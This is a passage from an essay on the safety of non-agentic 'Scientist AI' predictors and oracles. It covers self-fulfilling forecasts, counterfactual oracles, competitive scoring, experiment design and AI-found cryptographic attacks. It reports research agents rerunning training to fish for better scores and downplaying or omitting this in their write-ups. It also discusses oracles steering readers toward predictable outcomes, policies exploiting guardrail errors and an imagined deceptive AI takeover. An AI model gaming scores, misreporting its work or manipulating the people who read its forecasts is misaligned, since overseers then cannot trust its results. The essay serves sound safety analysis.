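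A small change to the trial shows how this can happen. Suppose the foundation gives more money for every extra percentage point in the forecast, so that the chance of success is 20% plus six-tenths of the forecast. The only forecast that stays correct after release is 50%, but its expected error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. A forecast of 0% has an expected error of only 0.20, even though it is false because the trial would still have a 20% chance of success.

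Better scoring rules are only a partial solution. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in his model of yes-or-no forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that when a forecast has limited influence on a yes-or-no outcome, some rules make the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one. They also proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, as in a real trial, which can succeed, fail, stop early or reveal a side effect. Self-consistency wouldn't solve the problem in the original trial anyway, because the 10% forecast is self-consistent.

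The worry grows as the forecaster becomes more powerful. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a model which picks its forecasts for accuracy has an incentive to steer towards a stable, predictable world. That world may not be a good one, and they note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. They also doubt that people would reliably reject forecasts that look bad. For example, if a trusted model says that a share price will fall, each shareholder is better off selling, even though all of them would prefer the price to rise.

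Under consequence-invariant training, developers may not select a Predictor for its accuracy after release. That removes the most direct route to this behaviour, but there are others. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a model's own forecasts never influenced its historical training data, so the training neither rewards nor discourages taking such influence into account. How the model treats a forecast that does influence events depends on how it generalises. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) also mentions economic competition. If laboratories keep buying from the company with the best record, the market selects for accuracy after release even though no developer does.

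### Asking as if nobody will read the answer

One remedy is to score an oracle only when its answer could not have influenced anybody. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, whose answers a random process occasionally hides from everyone. When an answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a score of zero before anyone reads the answer. It therefore gains nothing by manipulating its readers, and its best strategy is to forecast what will happen if nobody sees the forecast.

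Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network and 26 imaginary companies. When the network's forecast became public, a company's profit changed to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6 without a forecast, a correct counterfactual answer is 6, and publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. During training, the network's error on hidden answers fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not. (A forecast of 10.5 would have stayed correct after publication.)

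So the answers accurately describe what would happen if nobody received them. In the drug trial, suppose that without a forecast the foundation would toss a coin to decide whether to fund the trial fully. The chance of success would then be 40%, so the oracle would report 40%. The foundation would see that this is below 50% and pay for the small trial, which has a 10% chance. The forecast would lower the chance of success even though the oracle had no incentive to do so.

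Somebody must also be able to check the hidden answers. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment whenever the process hides the answer. They must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

Scientist AI could do without the random hiding, because it can answer hypothetical questions. A user could ask how likely an event is, assuming someone deletes the answer immediately. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly moves the hiding into an imagined world that the system uses for planning. However, if the user's assumption contradicts the training data, the formula for a conditional probability divides zero by zero, and any answer satisfies it. Bengio and colleagues consider this dangerous because a hidden influence could then determine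 the answer. They suggest running a second copy of the system to estimate whether showing people the first copy's answer would do harm.

Even a consistent assumption can distort a model's forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues consider language models, which can be prompted only with something they could have observed. The model infers what kind of world would have produced that observation. People are unlikely to ignore a powerful forecaster, so a model told that they ignored it might infer that something very odd had happened, such as a deceptive AI having already taken over, and its forecasts would then describe that world.

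Hubinger and colleagues' improved version has people commit in advance to ignoring the model whenever a random number generator produces a certain number. The question then assumes that this number came up, which is unlikely but not strange. But the model might attribute the number to tampering. Other AI systems might also predict what the model would have said, and people would read those predictions instead. The researchers were pessimistic about just assuming that the answer goes unread, and concluded that people would probably have to ask about worlds without any powerful AI.

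A more ambitious aim is to build an oracle that ignores the effects of its own predictions when choosing them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls such an oracle "consequence-blind" and points out that it would have only one valid prediction to make, because it treats the rest of the world as fixed. It is hard to specify which effects the oracle should ignore. A forecast can affect its outcome by influencing its readers or other AIs. Hubinger and colleagues add that it can also do so by changing which questions people ask next.

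### Treating the answer as an intervention

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. They want the Predictor to foresee the effects of its answers, and they treat a released answer as an *intervention*, meaning a value set from outside, rather than as evidence about the world. If a good forecaster gives a drug trial a 10% chance of success, that is evidence against the drug. But if somebody simply set the forecast to 10%, the drug would be as good as before, and only later events, such as its funding, would change. The strange worlds that trouble Hubinger and colleagues shouldn't arise here, because nothing in the past has to explain an imposed forecast.

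The Predictor has one correct answer for each forecast the foundation might receive. If the system releases 70%, the chance of success is 70%. If it releases 10% or 40%, the chance is 10%. The ambiguity arises only in choosing which number to release. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the scaffold, whose code looks for forecasts that would still be correct after release, here 10% and 70%. If there are several, it chooses by explicit criteria that people have audited, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm.

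The steering still happens, but now where people can inspect it. Somebody has to decide whether the code should prefer the forecast that gets the trial funded. That is a decision about medical priorities, so greater accuracy can't settle it.

Sometimes any forecast would become wrong once people acted on it. Bengio and colleagues say the code can then release the forecast that comes closest, but an example from Hudson shows how badly this could turn out. A hospital's intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% leads to extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%. A forecast of 20% leads to no extra care, so the risk is 90%. The closest forecast is exactly 70%, which is not high enough for any of these patients to get extra care, so their risk is 90%,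 20 points above the forecast.

The guardrail might not catch this, because it compares releasing an answer with withholding it. If the hospital gives no extra care without a forecast, releasing a forecast of 70% makes nothing worse.

The hospital would do better to ask how likely the patient is to die with extra care and how likely without it. The answers, 20% and 90%, stay correct whatever the doctors decide. The foundation could likewise ask about the trial's chances at each funding level, which are 70% with full funding and 10% with partial funding. It would then be choosing between two trials, and the forecast would no longer determine its choice. For a Predictor trained only on fixed data, this seems the simplest way to avoid self-fulfilling predictions, as long as people know which decisions affect the outcome and can ask about each of them.

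### Making predictors compete

For a system that does learn from what happens after release, paired questions bring back the problem in another form. If it honestly answers 70% and 10%, the foundation funds the full trial, and the system's expected error is 0.21. If it falsely claims that full funding would give only a 5% chance, the foundation picks the small trial, so the false claim is never tested and the expected error is 0.09. Hudson reports that Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this for a single predictor if the user always takes the option that looks best.

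Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and score each one on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so that the scores sum to zero. A predictor can no longer raise its score by steering the user towards an easier question, because that helps the others just as much.

Suppose that two predictors both tell the foundation that full funding would give a 5% chance, and then one switches to the true 70%. Under one of Hudson's decision rules, the foundation uses the most favourable prediction for each option, so it pays for the full trial. The honest predictor has an expected error of 0.21, and its rival has an expected error of 0.65² + 0.21, or about 0.63. The honest one wins by 0.42, so the shared lie is unstable. Hudson proved that with this rule the user takes the best option in every *equilibrium*, a situation in which no predictor can do better by changing only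 its own report. Another theorem shows that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring works. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

In toy experiments, Hudson trained neural networks to predict the results of eight possible actions for a simulated user, who used the predictions to choose an action. Networks trained without competition became the most accurate about the chosen action, because they steered the user towards actions with predictable results. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results levelled off. With competition, accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Competition could also undo manipulation that a network had already learned. When the competing predictions came from slightly different versions of the same network, competition undid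 the manipulation faster and more thoroughly than removing the reward for it did.

The theorem assumes that all the predictors have the same information, an assumption Hudson would like to relax. It also assumes that each predictor treats its rivals' reports as fixed, which copies of one advanced model might not do. Hubinger and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could predict that similar models will answer similarly, and choose its own answer accordingly. Two copies might then both keep lying about the trial.

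Developers can't simply add joint scoring to Scientist AI as a further protection, because it scores predictors on what happened after people used their answers, and consequence-invariant training forbids that. It better suits developers who want to train forecasters on live results and accept that this creates incentives.

### Proposals that tamper with the evidence

The defence of oracles applies less well to proposed experiments than to probabilities. The experiment generator in the 2025 design learns only from imagined results, but its training still selects proposals by how much they would reduce uncertainty, which is an effect. The proposals therefore serve an aim, though it is a narrow one that the designers chose openly.

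Reducing uncertainty can go wrong in much the same way as reducing error. If the foundation decides on funding by coin toss, the trial has a 40% chance of success, and the uncertainty about its outcome is 0.97 bits. Cutting the funding lowers the chance to 10% and the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, even though nobody has learned anything about the drug.

The 2025 design avoids this version by measuring uncertainty over theories instead of outcomes. The funding does not change whether the drug works, and a small trial that would probably fail either way gives little evidence about it. But theories in medicine, ecology and economics are often about things that an experiment can change. For instance, a proposal that made a fishery collapse could settle a long dispute about how many fish it would contain in ten years.

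A proposal could also interfere with the instruments, files and people that supply the data. If the developers measured information gain by how certain the system was after each experiment, a battery protocol could score very well by recording every cell with a particular additive as long-lived, however long it actually lasted. The system would become almost certain that the additive helps. The formula in the 2025 design is less vulnerable to this, because a record that comes out the same under both theories has an expected gain of zero. But in practice a neural network estimates that gain, and if its estimate doesn't account for the false recording, it will rate the protocol as highly as one that records results accurately.

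The formula does not penalize getting genuine information from a source that nobody should use. For example, the quickest way to learn which electrolytes last might be to break into a competitor's computer and read the test results.

Bengio and colleagues would exclude such hacking from the scope of the experiment. They would also place the AI's own computations outside the hypothetical world in which it evaluates proposals. In that world, the AI has no code or memory that an experiment could reach, so a plan to alter them would achieve nothing. This is a neat way to stop the system from planning to tamper with itself. But the competitor's computer, the laboratory's software and the technician are all still inside the hypothetical world, so somebody has to write scope rules that protect them.

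Listing what an experiment may contain is probably easier than listing everything it may not. Ginkgo's laboratory let GPT-5 choose only listed ingredients in permitted volumes, so its designs could not include a break-in, for example. A researcher who asks for a free-text description of any experiment that would settle a question does not have this protection.

### A fact, a list and a plan

How much an answer can influence events depends largely on the question. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose answers don't depend on whether anyone hears them. Much of physics and chemistry is like this. For example, a solvent boils at the same temperature regardless of the model's answer. They think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make something unlikely happen by naming it. Asking whether a trial will attract enough money is closer to that kind. A factual question also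 gives the user a single claim to check, often against a measurement.

Ranking experiments requires a standard. If ordinary code computes the ranking from the Predictor's probabilities, a chemist can see the standard and redo the arithmetic for any item. If a neural network writes the list directly, the chemist sees the order but not the reason for it. Lists also leave a lot of room for influence, because there are 720 ways to recommend one recipe from the battery search but more than 10⁵⁵ ways to recommend the 32 recipes needed to fill every test channel.

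Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits this room by letting the oracle choose only from a short list of answers that people believe are safe. They warn that safe answers can become dangerous in combination. Even if every five-bit message is harmless, two oracles that each supply five bits could together produce a harmful ten-bit message.

They also describe how to judge an oracle that picks research projects. People fund the project it picks and another picked at random, then reward the oracle for the difference in results. The reward would break the rules for Scientist AI, but a laboratory could make the same comparison without rewarding the system, by testing a few random recipes alongside the recommended ones. The chemists would then learn whether the recommended recipes were better than random ones, and they would get data on recipes that the system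 never suggests.

Asking for a complete plan is more serious. To plan how to get a battery to last 1,000 cycles and pass its safety review, a system has to search for sequences of steps that achieve both. It chooses a plan for its effects, much as an agent chooses its actions. Bengio and colleagues concede that this could bring back some of the dangers of agents even without a reward. Choosing plans because they are likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward, and if the goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the search may find loopholes in them. The battery plan could test the cells under such gentle conditions that they pass, or split one hazardous step into several that each look routine. The reviewer has to judge how all the steps work together, including later ones that depend on results nobody has yet.

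In a LessWrong discussion, the defender of oracles thought that connecting an oracle to the world in a feedback loop could produce dangerous agency, but that asking it for a plan was much less worrying. The other participant found that plausible but not certain. One clear advantage of a written plan over an agent is that the rest of the plan stays the same when somebody crosses out a step.

That advantage lasts only until people go back to the system for a new plan, and then it matters what they report. A report that a cell failed after 80 cycles gives the system evidence about batteries. But if people say that the safety committee rejected step four and ask what to do instead, the system gets evidence about the committee, and the next plan may be designed to get past it.

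## What does science lose if the theorist cannot experiment?

Keeping an AI from running experiments holds science back only when the AI can't learn everything it needs from existing data, which is often the case. Some theories make the same predictions about everything one can observe without interfering and differ only about what happens when somebody interferes. The result of one experiment also usually affects which experiment is worth doing next. People would still run experiments, so the loss depends on how quickly and fully the AI receives the results.

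### What observation cannot settle

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 lithium cells until they fail and then opens them. Half have a thick film on the lithium, and 80% of those failed early, compared with 20% of the rest. The film might have worn out the cells, the wear might have produced the film, or moisture from the assembly might have caused both.

More data of this kind cannot show whether the film causes the failure or the failure causes the film. Write F for a thick film and E for early failure. The probability of finding both in the same cell is

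P(F, E) = P(F) × P(E | F) = P(E) × P(F | E)

We can read the first product as a story in which the film forms and then affects the failure, and the second as one in which the failure comes first and affects the film. Both products equal 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 here, and they are equal for any two variables, so any observations that fit one story also fit the other. Moisture can also explain the numbers. Suppose half the cells are damp, and 89% of the damp cells but only 11% of the dry ones develop a thick film. If the same percentages of damp and dry cells fail early, whether or not their film is thick, the laboratory will again find about 80% and 20%.

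A Predictor that gave each of these theories a probability of one third would still do so after a million more cells, which would only make its estimates of the 80% and the 20% more precise. A prior that favours short theories might break the tie, but only because of how the theories are written, not because of anything about batteries.

To decide between the theories with evidence, a chemist can pick cells at random and coat their lithium with a thick film before the test. Without random selection, the chemist might coat mostly damp cells. Statisticians write P(E | do(F)) for the probability of early failure when somebody imposes the film, and P(E | F) for the probability among cells that happen to have one. The theories predict different values for P(E | do(F)).

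| What the chemist does | If the film causes failure | If failure causes the film | If moisture causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a thick film and checks for early failure | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Imposes a thick film and checks for early failure | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Imposes early failure and checks for a thick film | 50% | 80% | 50% |

If 16 of 20 coated cells fail early, the probability that the film is the cause rises from one third to about 96%. Twenty cells are enough because the chemist intervened on them. In practice, few interventions directly affect only one variable. Charging a cell much too fast, for example, will make it fail early but may also thicken the film directly.

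An AI theorist can learn just as much from a record of someone else coating randomly chosen cells as from coating them itself, and the scientific literature is full of such records. Sometimes an accident provides similar evidence, as when a supplier changes its process and every cell after a certain date has a thicker film. Astronomers have learned a great deal about stars without being able to alter one. But if nobody has tried the relevant intervention, someone else has to carry it out, and they also have to think of it if the AI may not suggest experiments.

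### Ten tests or 1,023

The order of experiments matters too. Suppose a material changes its structure at some temperature between 0 and 1,024 degrees, and a chemist wants to find the one-degree interval where this happens. She can heat a fresh sample to any temperature and see whether it has changed.

If she can choose each test after seeing the result of the last, she starts at 512 degrees. Either result rules out half of the 1,024 intervals, and each later test halves what remains. Since 2^10 = 1,024, ten tests are enough. If she has to fix all the tests in advance, she needs one at each of the 1,023 boundaries between intervals. Without a test at 300 degrees, for example, she could not distinguish a change at 299.5 degrees from one at 300.5.

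Choosing each test based on the last result therefore reduces the work about a hundredfold, and the AI keeps this advantage even if people run the tests. It suggests 512 degrees, a person heats the sample and reports the result, and the AI suggests the next temperature. Ten tests are still enough, but the search takes ten weeks if people do one test a week, compared with ten hours if a robot does one an hour.

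People can also recover some of the time by testing several samples at once.

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests | Time at one round a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 weeks |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 5 weeks |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 2 weeks |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 week |

A laboratory with 32 channels, like the one in the battery search, could finish in two rounds. Being able to change the plan just once provides most of the benefit of adapting.

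The example makes adaptation look better than it usually is. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* collects more typical figures from statistics. Researchers who check a trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the usual number of subjects, and shifting effort towards whatever is hardest to measure can improve on an even split by 50% or more. Adaptive searches are also sensitive to errors. If each temperature test is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%, and a mistake in the first test sends the search into the wrong half.

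Still, a rule that prevented the theorist from adapting would be much worse for science than one that slowed it down. Scientist AI's design comes close to preventing adaptation in one respect, because Bengio and colleagues let new results reach the Predictor only through retraining. If each training run took a month, the ten-week search would take most of a year. The chemist could avoid the wait by putting the results in her next question. That would weaken the separation only slightly here, because she has to tell the system only that the change happens between 512 and 768 degrees. In a messier project, she would weaken it more because she would have to describe months of results and decisions.

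### When waiting for people is expensive

The delay people add matters less the longer the experiment itself takes. If an experiment takes time e and people add time h to each round, removing the people speeds up the research by a factor of at most (e + h)/e.

Separating the theorist from the experiments slows research only slightly where the experiments themselves take a long time, as in much of chemistry and medicine, but greatly where they are programs. Suppose a battery test runs for 28 days and people need another three to read the suggestion, assemble the cells and report the results. Removing those three days would make the research 31/28, or about 1.1, times as fast. If the experiment is a program that runs for an hour and then waits 24 hours for somebody to look at it, removing the wait would make the research 25 times as fast.

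Choosing better experiments can also save more time than carrying them out faster. If an AI's suggestions reduced the battery search from 30 rounds to 10, the search would take 310 days instead of 930. Removing the people as well would reduce it to 280. These numbers are invented, but they show how a theorist who only advises could deliver most of the gain in a field where experiments are slow.

Measuring this in a real laboratory would be better. OpenAI and Ginkgo's closed loop ran for six months without a parallel arm in which people approved each round, so the results don't show how much time it saved by leaving people out.

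### One system chooses and another executes

The best evidence on dividing the work comes from AI research, where the experiments are programs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments when they cannot run them. The model under test, called the Researcher, described each experiment in words and read a report of the result. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code in every attempt. Software prevented the Researcher from running experiments or seeing the code. The eight tasks included selecting data to train a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an AI training chip.

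Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the Researcher's job with the same coding agent and the same budget. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's for the same result, so a model that needs 10 hours where the expert needed 20 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed the result. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

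So a model that ran no experiments itself chose them more efficiently than the best of the experts. To check whether direct access would have improved performance further, Jaffe and Sherburn tested Opus 4.8 both as a Researcher working through the coding agent and doing both jobs itself. It scored 0.84 with the jobs divided and 0.80 with them combined, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. That uncertainty is large, and the data are compatible with the division reducing the model's efficiency by about 30% or increasing it by about 65%. The divided version also cost nearly twice as much, $190 per run instead of $101, because several models had to write to each other.

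This supports the idea that an AI can choose experiments well and leave others to run them. The support is weaker when those others are human, because the coding agent could start work at once and didn't have to order materials. The result is also little evidence about an AI that only theorises. The Researcher was told to get the highest possible score and could see the score change after each experiment, whereas Scientist AI's designers want a theorist without goals.

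Other results in *TasteVal* suggest how far a theorist could get by thinking. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the results of earlier ones. Guessing that the next score would equal the last gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.21. The models closed about half of the gap between these two errors. A model that can predict an experiment's result doesn't have to spend computing time running it, but these models still needed experiments to close the rest of the gap.

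Waiting for results can even be useful. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it searched the literature more widely and often wrote down numerical predictions before the results came in. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, although the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement. A theorist that waits a week for people to run its experiments would have plenty of time to do the same.

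Poor feedback seems to do more damage than the lack of direct access. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks the drop isn't statistically significant, but it suggests that a chemist who reports only that the cell "didn't work" may hinder the theorist more than one who takes another week and sends all the measurements.

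### Freedom to experiment was not enough

Agents that could run their own experiments did badly when the task was to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. The standard was a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither of the two main models had seen it. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and did everything itself, from the idea to the analysis.

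GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, still didn't fully solve the task. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and executing them are bottlenecks.

These agents could run any experiment within a large budget, so something other than access held them back. One finding favours dividing the work between theorist and experimenter, though the test does not show that a pure theorist would have done better. Both agents reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. If people or a separate system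 had run the experiments, they would have known how many runs there were. In *TasteVal*, too, the agent that did both jobs was slightly more inclined to chase random variation in its scores.

The two tests seem to contradict each other mainly because their tasks differ. In *TasteVal*, a model got a quick score after every attempt and could make steady progress by improving known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model check 540 of the submissions against the literature, and it found none with a truly new component. The human experts' submissions had none either, so 40 hours of computing may be too little for anyone to invent much. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise notes that agents have succeeded mostly at narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

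An AI theorist would also have to choose problems, which the models did not have to do in either test. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals from six language models with the work of human researchers in four areas. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas that people pursued. They often chose the same tasks and methods as people but rarely the same concrete plans.

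Experts who didn't know which proposals came from an AI gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper, which suggests that the low match doesn't just reflect original ideas. They thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human ones in their chance of success. This makes human judgement more valuable for now, and is a reason to let people choose among an AI's suggestions even if safety is not a concern.

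### Will agents outcompete tools?

Even if this division of labor works, laboratories may not keep it. Branwen argues that agents will outcompete "tool AIs", which compute answers for people to review and act on.

One reason is economic. As the AI gets faster, people take up a larger share of the total time. If a person causes half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, for example, speeding up everything else can at most double the algorithm's speed. People may also stop adding anything. In chess tournaments that allowed computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

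Chess is a favourable case for AI because a program can learn the game entirely by playing against itself, whereas a battery model can't learn how long a real cell lasts without data from physical tests. But the economic argument seems right for research whose experiments are programs, since a company that waits a day for each result would fall far behind one that doesn't.

The other reason is that agents should become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. Branwen gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act, and then it is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance, so a more capable agent could still be more dangerous.

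However, most of the choices that Branwen lists don't affect the outside world. They include which part of an input a network concentrates on, how long it computes and which examples it trains on. A system with no real-world goals could make all of these choices. The experiment generator that Bengio and colleagues proposed would already pick its own training examples. The theorist does lose the ability to get new data from the world, but it recovers much of that if people run the experiments it suggests. So the argument that tools will be slower is stronger than the argument that they will be less intelligent.

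A tool could also recommend that its owners let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with its owners' resources. The AI itself may be the most capable of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the same problem with the question of how to cure cancer, since the answer could include building an agent to do it. The owners could refuse, but they would be rejecting the plan rated highest by the tool they trust most, perhaps while a competitor accepted a similar one.

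### Does science have to act in the world?

A deeper objection is that science as a whole is a form of action. In a 2024 online debate about AI science systems, one side used the example of a fusion rocket. Nobody has simulations good enough to design one, so the designers would have to build parts, measure how they fail and try again. Asking an AI to do all of this means asking it to achieve something in the world. The same side argued that even the standard of good research comes from outside research, because people judge research partly by whether it helps them reach their goals.

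Their opponent conceded that a system that did all of science would have to do real-world tasks and would be dangerous. He thought there was still plenty of room for an assistant that comes up with theories and leaves the experiments to others. So they disagreed more about how much of the value of science an assistant could provide than about whether theory can be separated from experiment.

The critics' hardest case was a cure for cancer. An AI's designers can define a cure only in terms of patients who are alive and healthy, so it seems that the AI must try to bring about a future with such patients. One possible answer is to have it look for treatments that would work on hypothetical patients. But the AI may not need a definition of a cure. It can estimate what a molecule does to a certain type of cell, while doctors decide which effects they want and whether patients are getting better.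 The drawback is that the doctors have to combine the AI's answers into a treatment, and nobody else will notice if a series of accurate answers isn't leading to one.

This kind of partial automation already covers a lot of useful work, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes. Bengio and colleagues add that most research stays within one domain, so AI systems that know only that domain may be enough for now. They suggest a general but non-agentic system could help train these specialized systems.

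Some closed loops don't need much intelligence either. A few lines of ordinary code could run the whole temperature search by setting the oven to the middle of the remaining range each time. That would cut the ten weeks to ten hours without giving a powerful AI any control over the oven. The hard cases are projects, most clearly AI research, in which nobody can write down the rule for choosing the next experiment and waiting for people also slows the work a lot.

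### An agent built on an honest Predictor

Bengio offered a different answer to the demand for agents in an April 2026 interview with Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin says the main practical objection to Scientist AI is that the world wants agents and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio said the honest Predictor could be the basis of an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees.

The Predictor can already estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A scaffold could get this estimate for many actions and carry out the one with the highest probability. In a battery laboratory, it would compare many experiments this way, run the best one, add the result to the next query and repeat. This closed loop would recover all the speed lost by separating the theorist from the experiments.

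Searching for the best action creates a new danger, though, because a dangerous action that the guardrail misses may also be the one that scores highest. Suppose a scaffold considers 10,000 laboratory protocols, 100 of which are dangerous, and the guardrail catches 99 of those. A scaffold that picked at random from the rest would choose the remaining dangerous protocol about once in 9,900 tries. But if that protocol looks the most effective, perhaps because it skips a safety step, a scaffold that always picks the highest-scoring protocol will choose it every time.

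Bengio has a similar concern. He said that a clever *policy*, the part of an agent that selects actions, could find the guardrail's mistakes, as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's safety rules. He would therefore use one neural network as both the policy and the guardrail, and train it not to strongly favour actions whose harm estimates are unreliable. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, so that the system could reject an action when that reliability was low.

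This keeps part of the separation if ordinary code queries the Predictor and picks the actions. The Predictor still gets no reward for what happens in the world, and people can read the goal in the code. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that any agency should be in "explicit, auditable scaffolding". But the same system now does both theory and experiment, and the only separation left is between estimating an action's effects and choosing the action. A laboratory agent also gets back the affordances that Fornasiere and colleagues want to limit, along with a goal from its user.

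Putting a policy inside the same network would give up more, because developers would have to train it to propose actions that achieve goals. They might be able to do this without using real outcomes, by scoring its proposals against the Predictor's own estimates in imagined cases. Training would then favour proposals that the Predictor overrates, which is why Bengio wants to restrain the policy where the estimates are uncertain. If the developers instead rewarded proposals that had worked in the laboratory, they would be using the kind of training that Scientist AI was supposed to replace.

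Bengio said in the interview that the mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the network judging its own uncertainty correctly. The guarantee rests on much the same argument as the Predictor's safety bound, in which serious harm requires many coordinated errors that training does not reward. But an agent is supposed to take coordinated steps towards a goal, so the argument works only if training can reward useful coordination without making harmful coordination more likely. Bengio and colleagues do not try to show this in the paper they published three months after the interview.

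The agent would also be expensive. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail could be smaller than the leading models because it specialises in predicting harm, but the agent would probably need about as much computing power as they do. LawZero could not pay for that alone. Wiblin mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory, and who think it may arrive too late to matter. If they are right about the timing, laboratories that want a closed loop will build it with the agents they already have.

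## Which dangers remain if the AI only produces theories?

Some theories are dangerous for people to know, even if nobody builds an agent on top of the Predictor and the theorist stays honest, has no goals and never touches an instrument. The danger depends largely on how much physical work it takes to do harm with a theory. Cryptography requires almost none, while in biology and chemistry someone has to obtain materials, handle them skilfully and test the result.

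### When the idea is nearly the whole product

Cryptographic algorithms are mathematical methods for keeping data private and proving who sent a message. An attack on one is also mathematics, and if it is efficient enough, anyone with a computer can run it as a program.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signature methods now in use. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model worked with one researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage.

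HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the grid. Nobody knew whether HAWK's grid had a symmetry that could be found efficiently until Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the HAWK team withdrew it from consideration.

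Mythos Preview worked as a team of agents with a target and tested its ideas by running code on an isolated computer, so it was not a goal-free theorist. But the risk came from the finding itself. The missing piece of the attack was a fact about a mathematical object, and Scientist AI is supposed to be good at establishing such facts. If someone had asked an honest system whether HAWK's grid had a usable symmetry, and it had explained its answer by writing out the symmetry, the answer would have contained most of the attack.

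Nobody was relying on HAWK yet. The same project also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects a lot of internet traffic, but the attack doesn't affect the full cipher. More serious findings followed on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They don't say which algorithms are affected. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had previously planned.

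Outsiders can't easily judge how serious this is, and official descriptions differ. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), in a notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

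Withholding a theory only works until somebody else finds it. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third may well do the same. The ability is also not limited to one model. On a benchmark described in The Hacker News (2026), five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier encryption schemes and 6 to 12 of the full-strength ones.

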